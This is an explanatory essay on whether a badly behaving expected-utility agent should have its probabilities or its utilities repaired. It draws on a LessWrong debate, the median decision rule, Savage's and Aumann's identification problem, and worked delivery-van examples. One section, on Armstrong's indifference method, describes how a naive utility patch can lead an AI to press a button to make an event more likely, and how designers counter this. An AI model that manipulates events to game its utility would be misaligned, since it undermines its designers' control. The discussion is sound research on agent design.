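# When an Expected-Utility Agent Misbehaves: Change Its Probabilities or Its Utility Function?

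## The question, and the argument over whether beliefs are exempt from repair

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose when it can't be sure what its acts will lead to. The agent has a probability, from 0 to 1, for each way the world might be. It also has a utility for each outcome, which is a number representing how strongly it prefers that outcome to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average, calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. The agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

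The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), divides the theory into a utility function, a probability function, and an "aggregation norm", or decision rule, that combines the two into a ranking of acts.

When an expected-utility agent chooses badly, someone must decide whether to change its probabilities or its utility function. According to one view, only the utilities may be adjusted, because beliefs must reflect the world and nothing else. Opponents reply that a faulty picture of the world and a faulty statement of what the agent should want are both bugs, and that each should be fixed where it occurs. The disagreement matters to anyone who builds decision-making software, and to older puzzles about gambling in which expected-utility theory recommends choices that hardly anyone would make.

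### One bad choice with several possible causes

Suppose a delivery firm has a program that sends each van over a mountain road or along a valley road. The mountain road is quicker, but it ices over one morning in five, and any van that takes it then will crash. The firm's preferences fit these utilities: 10 for a quick run over a clear mountain road, 4 for a trip through the valley in any weather, and −40 for a crash. The mountain road has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) = 0. The valley road has an expected utility of 4, so a sound program takes it.

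Three other programs all send the van over the mountain.

| Program | Probability of ice | Utility of a crash | Decision rule | Score of the mountain road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.20 | −40 | highest expected utility | 0 | valley |
| Wrong belief | 0.05 | −40 | highest expected utility | 7.5 | mountain |
| Wrong utility | 0.20 | −10 | highest expected utility | 6 | mountain |
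| Wrong rule | 0.20 | −40 | highest median outcome | 10 | mountain |

"Wrong" means something different in each row. A probability of 0.05 is wrong because ice forms more often than that. A utility of −10 is wrong because the firm minds a crash much more than that and the program is supposed to serve the firm, not because of any fact about the road. The median rule compares acts by their middling outcome, so a one-in-five chance of a crash doesn't affect the comparison, however bad the crash would be. A manager who sees only that the vans take the mountain road can't tell which of the three faulty programs the firm has bought.

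Beliefs do have one practical advantage in fault-finding, because forecasts leave a record that anyone can score. An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the things it calls 70% likely happen. If ice forms on two of ten mornings, a program that gave ice a 20% chance every morning is calibrated, and one that gave it a 5% chance isn't. A common measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and result, with ice counted as 1 and no ice as 0. Lower scores are better. The 20% program scores (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16, and the 5% program scores 0.1825.

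An agent's world model, the part that produces its probabilities, needs more than calibration to be good. A program that can tell cold mornings from mild ones might assign a 50% chance of ice to four cold mornings, two of which turn out icy, and 0% to the six mild ones. It is also calibrated, and it scores 0.10. Ten mornings are weak evidence of calibration, though. If the true chance of ice were 5%, two or more icy mornings would still occur in about 9% of ten-day runs. A few months of records would be enough to check the probabilities for ice, but no feasible record would be enough for an event to which a program assigns a probability of one in a billion.

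A manager can check the probability of 0.05 against a count of icy mornings, but no count can show that a crash is worth −40. To check that utility, she has to find out what the firm prefers, either by asking people or by watching what they choose when they know the odds.

### The argument of 2013

The claim that beliefs are exempt from this kind of repair appeared in compact form in 2013 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The occasion was *Pascal's Muggle*, a post in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to keep expected utility calculations from breaking down when a stranger promises absurdly large benefits. He proposed lowering the prior probability of a hypothesis (its probability before considering the current evidence) in proportion to the number of people you could affect if it were true.

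One commenter summarized the reasoning behind the remedy in four steps. First, the utility function is not open to revision. Second, it must therefore be free to grow without limit, since a person who cares equally about every life saved puts no ceiling on the value of saving more. Third, with unlimited utilities, the sum that gives an act's expected utility may not converge to a number, which leaves the agent with nothing to compare. Fourth, because the utility function is fixed, the probabilities must change.

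The commenter thought this had things backwards, and argued as follows:

1. The utility function is there to express preferences.
2. If it is causing the agent to take wrong actions, it makes sense to change it until it expresses them better.
3. The probability distribution is a map of the world, and should match the world as closely as possible.
4. So it "should not be modified on account of badly-behaved utility computations".

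Step 2 concedes less than it seems to, because it assumes that the utility function is causing the trouble, which is true of only one of the three programs in the table above. By itself, a van on the mountain road is evidence against the whole combination of belief, utility and rule, and step 2 doesn't help until somebody has worked out which of them is at fault.

Step 4 is also narrower than people tend to assume. It rules out changing a belief merely because the agent behaved badly, but bad behaviour is often how people discover that a belief is wrong. If three vans crash in a fortnight, the manager has learned something about ice, and she should raise the program's 0.05 probability for that reason.

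Yudkowsky had accepted the standard in step 3 before anyone raised it against him. He wrote that a penalty on probability is an epistemic feature, one that changes what an agent believes as well as what it does, and he asked what state of reality could make the penalised probabilities true frequencies. He sketched one, a multiverse that divides a finite amount of "reality" among everything in it, but said he was confused about the subject. He also admitted that the sketch appealed to him partly because the sums would then converge. That admission damages his case, because a world's convenience for decision theory is no evidence that anybody lives in it. Another reader objected more generally that if the best available decision theory and the best available theory of knowledge together yield absurd conclusions, we should find out which of them is wrong, and that working around the conflict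 postpones this.

### The replies

The most probing reply in the thread concerned agents whose utility function refers to someone else's preferences. Suppose the delivery program has no fixed utility for a crash and is instead told to value outcomes as the firm's owner would on full reflection. If the program and the manager then disagree about a route, the commenter pointed out, the manager isn't necessarily right. The program may have the better estimate of what the owner wants, in which case the manager should defer to it and leave its utilities alone. The manager may also be wrong about the probabilities, since a program that is good at forecasting ice may know more about the road than she does.

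On the other hand, the code that builds the map may have a bug, and then someone should fix it. And if there is a bug in the indirect definition of utility, someone should fix that. The two cases looked alike to this commenter, who ended by asking why preference should be any easier to debug than a world model. (Agents that learn what people want from what people do raise further problems of their own.)

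This seriously weakens step 2. It does not refute step 4, because "fix the bug in the world-modelling code" is advice to make the agent's model of the world more accurate, which the original commenter had never opposed.

Another reader doubted that either component deserves much trust, because in practice people are very unsure of both their utility functions and their probability estimates. Accurate estimates require an accurate model of the world, which is extremely hard to get. The reader also questioned whether rationality requires trusting your current estimates if you have reason to think that future evidence will change them drastically or that something has corrupted them. Even a flawlessly designed AI could be corrupted by cosmic rays flipping bits in its memory.

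Expecting a large revision is less worrying than corruption, because it is compatible with full trust in the present estimate. Suppose a program estimates the probability of ice at 0.2 tonight, and calculates that the morning's weather report will move that estimate to either 0.8 or 0.05, with a one-in-five chance of 0.8. Its average future estimate is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2, the same as its present one, so there is no reason to change the estimate tonight even though the report is certain to change it. A flipped bit or a carelessly chosen prior, however, is a reason to distrust the present estimate itself.

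*Pascal's Muggle* gives an example of that second kind of distrust. Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, then sees evidence that favours it by 10¹⁰ to 1. Mechanical updating raises the probability to 10⁻⁹⁰, which is still negligible. Yudkowsky thinks this is the wrong response, because misleading evidence that strong should turn up only about once in ten billion tries. A well-calibrated agent who gets one try a day should expect to wait about ten billion days for it. An agent who sees it sooner should suspect that the evidence is weaker than it looks or that the prior was a mistake. He grants that only an imperfect reasoner would ever say "I was wrong about my prior", and he requires that the evidence actually be shown to him, not just imagined. So a prior can be repaired, and in this case an observation justifies the repair.

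Working statisticians routinely change their priors. In the comments under *Against Expected Utility*, another LessWrong post, Houshalter maintained that argument can't settle a disagreement over priors, because two agents with different priors will reach different conclusions from the same evidence. That is too strong, since under fairly mild conditions their conclusions converge as data accumulate, provided neither prior rules out the truth. A commenter replied that a statistician picks a prior as a compromise between summarising what is known and letting the data overturn it. The data may then show that the prior was entirely wrong, for instance because they plainly don't come from the family of distributions it covered. The statistician then changes the prior. This practice is called model checking.

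### The argument restated, and whether belief patches are worse

In reply, the original commenter denied having told anyone to trust their current estimates. The commenter held that probabilities should reflect reality as closely as possible, that utilities should reflect preferences as closely as possible, and that neither should be changed for any other reason. On this view, adjusting utilities ad hoc to get the right behaviour is a bad idea, and adjusting expectations about reality to get it is worse.

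The restated position is better and more even-handed than the original. Step 2 treated wrong action as a reason to revise the utility function. The restatement counts wrong action only so far as it is evidence about what somebody prefers, and it keeps nothing of the exemption for beliefs except the word "worse".

The delivery program that underrates crashes at −10 has the right probability of ice, 0.20. The manager could get its vans into the valley by raising that probability to 0.35, since the mountain road would then score 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × (−10) = 3, which is less than the valley's 4. But the program would use the same false number everywhere else, including in what it tells customers and how much salt it orders. Houshalter calls the probability function "sacred" because anyone who knows where an agent's beliefs have been distorted can exploit it by offering bets on them. For example,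 the program would pay 34 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the road ices over, although the ticket is worth only 20 cents.

The false belief is also unstable, because accurate learning can undo it. Suppose the program treats its 0.35 estimate as if it came from 20 past mornings, 7 of them icy. After 100 real mornings, 20 of them icy, its estimate falls to 27/120, or 0.225. The program takes the mountain road whenever its estimate is below 0.3, so it sends the vans back over the mountain.

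The manager could instead leave the program's probability of ice at 0.05 and change its utility for a crash from the correct −40 to −120. The mountain road then scores 9.5 − 6 = 3.5, so the program chooses the valley. This patch gives gamblers no new way to make money from the program, though they can still exploit its old error about ice by buying a ticket worth 20 cents for 6 cents. Later the firm buys the program a good forecasting service. On a mild morning with a 10% chance of ice, the firm would want the mountain road, which scores 9 − 4 = 5 by its real preferences. With the crash still at −120, the program scores that road at −3 and takes the valley. More weather data won't restore the −40, because evidence updates the program's beliefs, not its utilities.

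So a false belief affects more decisions than a false utility, but it doesn't last as long. Which does more harm depends on how widely the agent uses the false number and how much it keeps learning. A false belief may well be worse for an agent with many tasks and an active market in bets against it, but the thread contains no argument that this is true of every agent.

### Direction of fit

Step 3 draws on an older philosophical idea, that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round the shops with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopping list, the man has made a mistake in his shopping and corrects it by changing what's in the basket, whereas if the basket doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. In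 a 1987 paper, Michael Smith described the difference by what the two states tend to do. Roughly, a belief that there is tea in the cup tends to disappear when you see that the cup is empty, whereas a desire for tea tends to persist and leads you to make some.

Formal decision theory has a somewhat similar structure. The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* lists what the standard model requires of an agent. Its degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability and meet some further constraints, such as a principle that coordinates them with objective chances. The agent must also update them by conditionalizing on sensory evidence, which means adopting the probabilities it already held on the supposition that the evidence was true. Its utilities must cohere in a certain way with its beliefs and with whatever it values for its own sake. Some of these requirements tie the agent's probabilities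 to the world, but none specifies what it should value for its own sake.

In this model, the utility of most things already depends on beliefs, which complicates the division between the two. Taking the mountain road is worth 7.5 to the program that gives ice a probability of 0.05, and 0 to the one that gives it 0.2, though both assign the same utilities to the outcomes. Someone who finds the wrong utility attached to an intermediate goal may therefore be looking at a wrong belief. Only the utilities of final outcomes are independent of beliefs.

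Direction of fit doesn't settle whether the utilities of an agent that somebody has built can be mistaken. The −10 in the faulty delivery program works like a shopping list, in that the program acts to bring the world into line with it. But the firm wrote that number down to record how much it minds a crash, and as a record it is false. Similarly, a shopper who misheard the list his wife dictated can buy everything on it and still come home with the wrong things. An artificial agent's utilities nearly always both guide its actions and record what someone else wants. That is why the reply about indirectly defined utility has force, and why "utilities can't be mistaken" is a poor guide to engineering, whatever its merits as an account of a person's own desires.

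### Two readings of "not up for grabs"

The sentence that started the 2013 argument was already a slogan with its own entry on the LessWrong wiki. PeerInfinity, Davis and colleagues (2009) discussed whether it should have one in *The utility function is not up for grabs*. In January 2012, two more contributors to that discussion interpreted the slogan in opposite ways.

DanielLC thought the claim was backwards and that the utility function *is* up for grabs. DanielLC argued that you can have whatever utility function you like, but have no choice about posterior probabilities because they follow necessarily from the priors. Vladimir Nesov answered the next day that the utility function is like a prior, and that you can't change it because it is part of the problem statement.

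They were probably talking about different stages. Once a decision problem is set, the utilities are given, and an agent that rewrites them to make the problem easier has solved a different problem. Before that, whoever is designing the agent is free to choose its utilities. Neither reading exempts beliefs from repair. DanielLC's point covers only the step from prior to posterior, not the choice of prior. Nesov treats priors and utilities the same way, as fixed for the agent and, presumably, open to change by whoever sets the problem.

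The slogan came up again under Yudkowsky's post, in a quarrel about bounded utility functions, whose values stay between two fixed numbers. A commenter wrote that you use one if and only if your preferences happen to be bounded, not because it makes decisions more convenient. The advocate of bounds answered that this proves too much. Human preferences are inconsistent in ways that no utility function can represent, so by the same reasoning nobody should use a utility function at all. On this view, preferences are what's not up for grabs, and people had been using the slogan to protect the utility function, which is merely an encoding of preferences and can be criticised and replaced like any other encoding.

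A third participant added a sensible point. If a claim about your preferences, such as "I value every additional life equally", makes decisions awkward and you're not sure it's true, gathering evidence about it may be a better use of time than designing a decision procedure that accommodates it. But it's cheating to keep gathering evidence until the claim looks false and then stop, and people can cheat in the same way with beliefs.

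A further argument for repairing utilities, from another LessWrong discussion, is that utility functions are already so complicated and poorly understood that there is room in them for a fix. Utilities rest on psychology, while the rules of reasoning and evidence are comparatively simple and rest on mathematics, so a special exception would spoil them. This is a persuasive reason not to amend Bayes' theorem because a van crashed, but changing an agent's probabilities does not require changing the rules. The program that puts ice at 0.05 obeys every rule of probability. It has a bad starting estimate or too little data, and the world model that produced the estimate may be as complicated and poorly understood as any utility function. Poor understanding is also an odd reason to prefer a part for repairs, because it makes a fix easy to add only by leaving nobody able to tell whether the fix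 is correct.

### Changing the decision rule

The commenter who defended the agent's beliefs had noticed that his argument left another option. The fault might be in how the agent combines its probabilities and utilities, in which case neither should change. He tried out a rule he called somewhat crazy, which judges each act by its median utility instead of its average. The median is the highest utility that the act has at least a 50% chance of reaching or beating.

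Houshalter argues for this option. He thinks we may change an agent's utilities, because they are subjective, but not its probabilities. However, he doubts that changing utilities will help. Suppose a cap near 1,000 makes saving 2,000 lives worth only 0.001% more than saving 1,000. The agent will then refuse a 1% risk of losing 1,000 lives in exchange for a 99% chance of saving 2,000. The cap was meant to make the agent ignore tiny probabilities, but the agent now ignores large and likely gains. A critic replied that Houshalter had tried only a linear utility function and a cap that was far too low. Houshalter concludes that the decision rule is to blame because, he says, maximizing expected utility is the best policy only as the number of bets approaches infinity, and real agents make finitely many.

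That history of the theory was heavily criticised, with some justice. The usual case for expected utility is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that any preferences satisfying a few axioms are equivalent to maximising the expectation of some utility function. The theorem applies to a single choice and does not depend on long runs. Houshalter replied that he knew the theorem and rejected one of its axioms, independence. This axiom requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a gamble between A and some third thing C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds. A median agent easily violates it. The agent prefers a valley trip to a crash, but if each is combined with an 80% chance of a clear mountain run, it no longer cares whether the remaining 20% is a valley trip or a crash, because the median is 10 either way.

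That example shows the flaw in the proposal, which the commenter who made it in 2013 saw at once. The median is insensitive to extreme outcomes with tiny probabilities, as he wanted, but it is just as insensitive to extreme outcomes with a probability of 49%. To use smaller numbers than his, suppose one gamble has a 49% chance of −1,000,000 and a 51% chance of +1, and another has a 51% chance of 0 and a 49% chance of +1,000,000. Their medians are 1 and 0, so an agent that maximizes the median chooses the first gamble, despite its 49% chance of losing 1,000,000.

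Defenders of the median rule rely on repetition. *Median utility rather than mean?* argues that over many problems of similar size, each rule gains the other's advantages, while the median agent still turns down absurd long shots and can handle gambles that have no average. The van example partly supports this. Suppose the utilities of separate trips add up, ice on one morning is independent of ice on the next, and the agent must pick a single road for the whole series. When planning three trips, a median agent still prefers the mountain, because the chance of meeting no ice is 51.2%, which makes the median total 30, against 12 for the valley. For four trips, the chance of no ice drops to 41%, so the median outcome on the mountain includes one crash and totals 30 − 40 = −10, against 16 for the valley. The agent then takes the valley, as the sound program does. If it may mix the roads, however,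 it prefers three trips over the mountain and one through the valley, which have a median total of 34.

There is also an inconsistency in the same figures. An agent that plans four trips at once sends at least one van through the valley, whether or not it is allowed to mix the roads, but an agent that uses the same rule to decide each morning separately sends all four over the mountain. Houshalter recognises this and makes the large demand that the agent choose a whole policy, covering every decision it will ever face, by its median result. Critics of the median rule objected that the comforting arithmetic depends on utilities adding up across decisions, when in reality decisions interact in much more complicated ways. They also argued that if the best thing about the median is how closely it approximates the mean, one might as well use the mean. Houshalter himself describes the median as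 a first attempt and expects better rules to be found.

### Three questions in one

In much of the 2013 thread, the participants talked past each other because they were answering different questions: what standard a repair should be judged by, which part of this agent is at fault, and which kind of fault is easier to find.

The commenter who defended the map seems to be right about what should justify a repair, and nobody in the thread really disagreed. A change to a probability needs a reason based on how the world is, and a change to a utility equally needs a reason based on what somebody prefers.

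Which part is at fault depends on the particular agent, so it has to be found by testing and can't be settled in advance by a principle about maps. The manager could put each program in a simulator, give it the exact chance of a crash on the mountain road, and raise that chance until the program switches to the valley. The sound program switches at 0.12. So does the one with the wrong belief, since its only error was about ice and the simulator supplies the correct odds. The program that values a crash at −10 switches at 0.30, and the median program at 0.50. To tell the program with the wrong belief from the sound one, the manager then compares their forecasts with the record of icy mornings. A program that maximised expected utility but valued a crash at −2 would also switch at 0.50, so she should repeat the test with a worse accident, which would lower that program's switching point but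 not the median program's.

Which fault is easier to find depends on the subject. For ice it is the belief, because there are many mornings and anyone can count the icy ones. For an event that can happen only once, or one to which the agent gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, there is nothing to count. A person asked what she wants may then have a clearer answer than any forecaster, unless the outcome is so far from her experience that she has no settled preference about it. The simulator also needs a program that will accept the stated odds and act on them. If an agent keeps its own opinion of the road whatever it is told, we can observe only its choices, and a belief in less ice can lead to the same choices as a milder dislike of crashes.

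## When changing beliefs and changing utilities produce the same behaviour

A van program that underestimates the chance of ice can make all the same choices as one that underestimates how bad a crash would be. In a wide range of decision problems, changing an agent's probabilities can have exactly the same effect on its behaviour as changing its utilities. The mathematics shows fairly precisely when this is possible.

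### Doubling the odds

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proved a simple case in his LessWrong post *Utility vs Probability*. He wanted an AI to behave as if some event X were more likely than it is, but he thought giving the AI a false belief was dangerous, partly because the belief might not last. So he looked for a change to its utilities that would have the same effect.

Suppose that nothing the agent does can affect whether X happens, and write ¬X for "not X". Let D(X) be the value of act A minus the value of act B if X holds, and let D(¬X) be the same difference if X doesn't hold. A's lead over B in expected utility is

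P(X) × D(X) + P(¬X) × D(¬X).

Now double the odds of X, which are the ratio P(X) : P(¬X). The new probabilities are 2P(X)/Ω and P(¬X)/Ω, where Ω = 2P(X) + P(¬X) makes them add up to 1. A's lead becomes

[2P(X) × D(X) + P(¬X) × D(¬X)] / Ω.

Alternatively, leave the probabilities alone and double every utility in the worlds where X holds. This doubles D(X), and A's lead becomes

P(X) × 2D(X) + P(¬X) × D(¬X).

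The two results differ only by the factor Ω, which is the same for every pair of acts, so both agents rank all the acts in the same order.

For example, let P(X) be 0.2. Act A is worth 10 if X holds and 0 otherwise, and act B is worth 0 if X holds and 4 otherwise.

| Agent | P(X) | Value of A if X holds | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 3.2 | B by 1.2 |
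| Doubled odds | 1/3 | 10 | 3.33 | 2.67 | A by 0.67 |
| Doubled utilities | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 3.2 | A by 0.8 |

Here Ω is 1.2, and 0.8 divided by 1.2 is 0.67. Halving the utilities in the worlds without X would have worked as well. Multiplying them by zero makes the agent act as if X were certain. Some designs for getting an AI to disregard an event use this idea.

### When the agent can influence the event

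Doubling a utility is only meaningful if the scale has a fixed zero, and utility scales in expected utility theory have no fixed zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with three holiday destinations. If someone is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, we can give Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1, or of 1, 4 and 5. Both scales represent the same preferences, but doubling Amsterdam's utility leaves it at 0 on the first scale and raises it from 1 to 2 on the second.

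As long as X is beyond the agent's control, where we set the zero of utility in the X worlds doesn't affect which acts the agent prefers. Moving the zero adds the same constant to every act's value in those worlds, and the constant cancels when we compare two acts. It no longer cancels if some acts make X more likely than others do.

Suppose an agent gets utility 5 if X holds and 6 if it doesn't, whatever else happens, and that pressing a button would raise P(X) from 0.2 to 0.5. The agent doesn't press the button, because doing so would lower its expected utility from 5.8 to 5.5. Doubling the utility in the X worlds changes the payoffs to 10 and 6. The agent now presses the button, because doing so raises its expected utility from 6.8 to 8.

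But suppose the designer had first subtracted 10 from every utility, which changes none of the agent's original preferences. The utilities would have been −5 and −4, and doubling the first would have made them −10 and −4. Pressing the button would then lower expected utility from −5.2 to −7, so the agent would not press it. Whether the agent wants X to happen therefore depends on the designer's arbitrary choice of scale. An agent with doubled odds and its original utilities never presses the button, because it still prefers 6 to 5.

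The proof fails at Ω. Since 2P(X) + P(¬X) equals 1 + P(X), Ω is constant only if P(X) is the same whichever act the agent chooses.

Armstrong's remedy is to add another constant to the utilities in the X worlds so that the agent expects equally good results whether or not X happens. If the payoff is 10 with X and 6 without it, the constant is -4. The agent then has no reason to press the button or to stop anyone else pressing it. In realistic cases, however, the designer needs access to the agent's own probabilities to calculate the constant. Later events can also upset the balance. Suppose X is a coin landing heads, and the agent doesn't mind how it lands. If somebody the agent dislikes then bets on heads, the agent will want tails. The designer therefore has to restore the balance for everything that could happen before X, which Armstrong says is why such designs become so complicated.

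### Utilities that attach only to outcomes

Armstrong's method gives more weight to the same outcome when X holds. A commenter on his post asked what happens if the utility function depends only on outcomes, as an ordinary list of utilities does.

The commenter imagined *n* possible worlds, *m* outcomes, and an agent that chooses between two acts after receiving evidence about which world it is in. Let M be a table with a row for each world and a column for each outcome. Each entry is the probability of that outcome in that world under the first act, minus its probability under the second. Each row sums to zero, because the outcome probabilities total 1 under either act. Multiplying each entry in a row by its outcome's utility and adding the results gives the first act's advantage in expected utility in that world.

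Multiplying the advantage in each world by that world's prior probability gives a list of *n* numbers, which the commenter called the agent's policy. When evidence arrives, the agent in effect multiplies each number by the probability of that evidence in that world, adds up the results, and takes the first act if the total is positive. The list therefore determines its choice between the two acts on any evidence. Two agents with the same list behave identically, even if their priors and utilities differ, and multiplying the whole list by a positive number does not change an agent's choices.

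For the sound delivery program, which gave ice a probability of 0.2 and used utilities of 10 for a quick mountain run, 4 for the valley and −40 for a crash, the mountain's entries are

- clear road: 0.8 × (10 − 4) = 4.8
- icy road: 0.2 × (−40 − 4) = −8.8.

A program that gives ice a probability of 0.05 can imitate this if its entries have the same ratio. Its entry for a clear road is 0.95 × 6 = 5.7, so its entry for an icy one must be −10.45, which requires a utility of −205 for a crash. The earlier patch of −120 keeps the vans in the valley on an ordinary morning, but after a weather report that favours a clear road by 1.5 to 1, the program with −120 sends them over the mountain, while the sound program and the one with −205 both keep them in the valley.

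The commenter then asked when a change of utilities can copy any change of belief, and gave two conditions. The first concerns probabilities of zero, because if a program gives ice a probability of exactly 0, no finite penalty for crashing will make it avoid the mountain. The second is that M be right-invertible, meaning that for any list of advantages, one for each world, some set of utilities produces it. The commenter expected this to hold in most practical cases, because there would be more possible worlds than outcomes.

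Copying an arbitrary change of belief requires more outcomes than worlds, which is the opposite of that expectation. The designer has to hit *n* arbitrary targets, one for each world, by adjusting *m* utilities, one for each outcome. Adding the same amount to every utility has no effect when the rows sum to zero, so only *m* − 1 adjustments are useful, and *m* must be greater than *n*. The delivery problem has three outcomes and two worlds, which is why the −205 could be found. Having more outcomes than worlds isn't always enough, because the acts must also affect the outcomes differently in different worlds.

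The copy can fail with two worlds and two outcomes. Suppose the firm cares only about punctuality and assigns 1 to a parcel arriving on time and 0 to its arriving late. Parcels sent by the mountain road always arrive on time on clear mornings and never on icy ones, while those sent by the valley road arrive on time 60% of the time in any weather. The mountain road is better by 0.4 on a clear morning and worse by 0.6 on an icy one. If the probability of ice is 0.2, the mountain road's expected utility is higher by 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. If that probability rises to 0.5, the valley road's is higher by 0.1.

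No utilities for "on time" and "late" can reproduce this behaviour. Widening the gap between them multiplies the 0.4 and the 0.6 by the same number, so the program still chooses the mountain at a probability of 0.2. Giving "late" the higher utility does send the van through the valley, but the program will then also choose the mountain whenever it is sure of ice, because the ice would make the van late.

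The two changes are equivalent again if the designer can treat "late on an icy morning" and "late on a clear morning" as different outcomes. Raising the probability of ice from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies its odds by 4, so the designer can instead multiply the utility gap between on-time and late delivery by 4 on icy mornings only. The valley's expected utility is then higher by 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.16. This is Armstrong's method again, and it needs a utility function that depends on the weather as well as on what happens to the parcel.

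Copying a change in utilities by changing probabilities is harder. Suppose the firm opens a depot in the valley, and the utility of a valley trip rises from 4 to 12. The valley is now better by 2 even when the mountain is clear. A program with the old utilities and a high enough probability of ice would also choose the valley on most mornings. But if a driver radios from the pass that the road is dry, that program takes the mountain, while the program with the new utilities still takes the valley. Changing a probability can scale the mountain's advantage of 6 on a clear road, but no positive probability can turn it into a disadvantage.

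The commenter thought this might be avoided by making some worlds impossible to tell apart by observation. For instance, a program could believe in a kind of ice that looks like dry road to every instrument. It would then avoid the mountain whatever the driver radioed, but no evidence could correct its belief.

### Why choices don't separate belief from utility

A general identity underlies Armstrong's method. If an agent has probabilities P, and both P and another set of probabilities Q give every state of the world a positive probability, we can replace P with Q and multiply the agent's utilities in each state *s* by P(*s*)/Q(*s*) without changing the expected utility of any act. This works because Q(*s*) cancels in each product of probability and utility, leaving P(*s*) times the old utility. Even someone who observed every choice the agent would ever make among these acts couldn't tell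 which pair of beliefs and utilities it had.

*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives an everyday example with two billionaires, April and Autumn. Both originally gave their money to a malaria charity. They thought that research on AI alignment had a 0.001% chance of succeeding and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. The research's expected value was therefore 100,000 lives, fewer than the malaria charity could save. April later decides that the research has a 10% chance of succeeding. Autumn still puts it at 0.001%, but moral arguments about future generations convince her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Both now put the research's expected value at a billion lives and donate to it instead. Their donations don't show which of them changed her mind about the probability of success.

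The standard attempt to separate probabilities from utilities is a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes the probabilities as given and derives only the utilities, but Savage derived both from preferences among acts, as Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. His theorem yields a single probability function only on the assumption that a given consequence has the same utility in every state of the world. If the utility function is state-dependent, the rescaling above works again and the probabilities are no longer unique.

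Robert Aumann questioned the assumption in a letter to Savage, published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). His example was a man whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. The man's willingness to bet money on her survival is supposed to reveal how likely he thinks it is, but money may not be worth the same to him if she dies.

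Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers several ways the husband might react. Suppose he thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving the operation, and he would enjoy every dollar half as much without her. A dollar he receives if she lives adds 0.5 to his expected utility, and a dollar he receives if she dies adds 0.25. He therefore bets like someone who values money equally whether or not she lives and thinks she has a two-in-three chance of surviving. If money would be worthless to him without her, he bets as if she were certain to survive.

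Savage's axioms exclude some of these husbands but not all. Suppose a husband would become cautious if his wife died, so that *x* dollars would then be worth only the square root of *x* to him. He is offered a bet on her death, which he gives a 50% chance, or a bet on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives. At stakes of $100 he prefers the second bet, which has an expected utility of 10 against 5. At stakes of $9 he prefers the first, by 1.5 to 0.9. The size of the prize changes which event he seems to think more likely, and this violates one of the axioms. But the husband who would enjoy money half as much if his wife died satisfies all of them. The axioms guarantee that *some* state-independent utility function fits his choices, but it's a further assumption that this function is really his.

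Savage accepted that the problem was serious but told Aumann that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along", as Tsakas (2023) reports in *Belief identification by proxy*.

Tsakas describes a woman whose husband has been paralysed by a neurological disease. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think his chance of recovery is 90%. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her when he is well and they can spend it together, she must think it is 75%.

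Now suppose the husband joins a drug trial, with an even chance of receiving the drug or a placebo. The wife cares whether he recovers, but given that outcome, she has no reason to care which he took. Her bets about the drug, with the outcome of his illness held fixed, do therefore reveal her beliefs. Suppose they show that she would put the chance he had the drug at 60% if he recovered and 20% if he didn't. Weighted by her probability that he recovers, these must average to the 50% she started with, so she must think he has a 75% chance of recovering overall. By Bayes' theorem, that means 90% on the drug and 60% on the placebo. Since the placebo does nothing, she must also have given him a 60% chance before the trial. Her indifference about the insurance then implies that a dollar is worth six times as much to her if he recovers. In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*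 (2022), Tsakas describes this as a duality, because identifying the beliefs also identifies the relative value of money across states.

His method replaces one assumption about the wife's utilities with another that is easier to accept, though it would fail if the drug had side effects she minded. Baccelli thinks any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond actual choices, such as what someone would prefer if the chances were different. The simulator that gives a delivery program the exact odds of a crash is a way to get such preferences from a machine.

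### The Jeffrey–Bolker theory

Savage's framework separates beliefs about states from utilities for consequences. In Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's theory, an agent instead has both a probability and a utility for every event, including its own acts. The utility of an event is how well the agent expects things to go if the event happens. Abram Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that the Jeffrey-Bolker theory is more realistic, because an agent can evaluate "the parcel arrives late" without evaluating complete descriptions of the universe.

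The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* confirms that preferences don't determine a single probability function in this theory. Unlike the ambiguity in Savage's theory, this one remains even if outcomes of equal utility must stay equal in every state.

In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Demski shows how different beliefs and utilities can produce the same behaviour. He represents each event by two numbers, its probability and its probability multiplied by its utility. When two events can't both happen, adding their corresponding numbers gives the two numbers for "one or the other". An event's utility is the second number divided by the first. Many ways of mixing the two numbers preserve the order of these ratios, and so preserve the agent's preferences.

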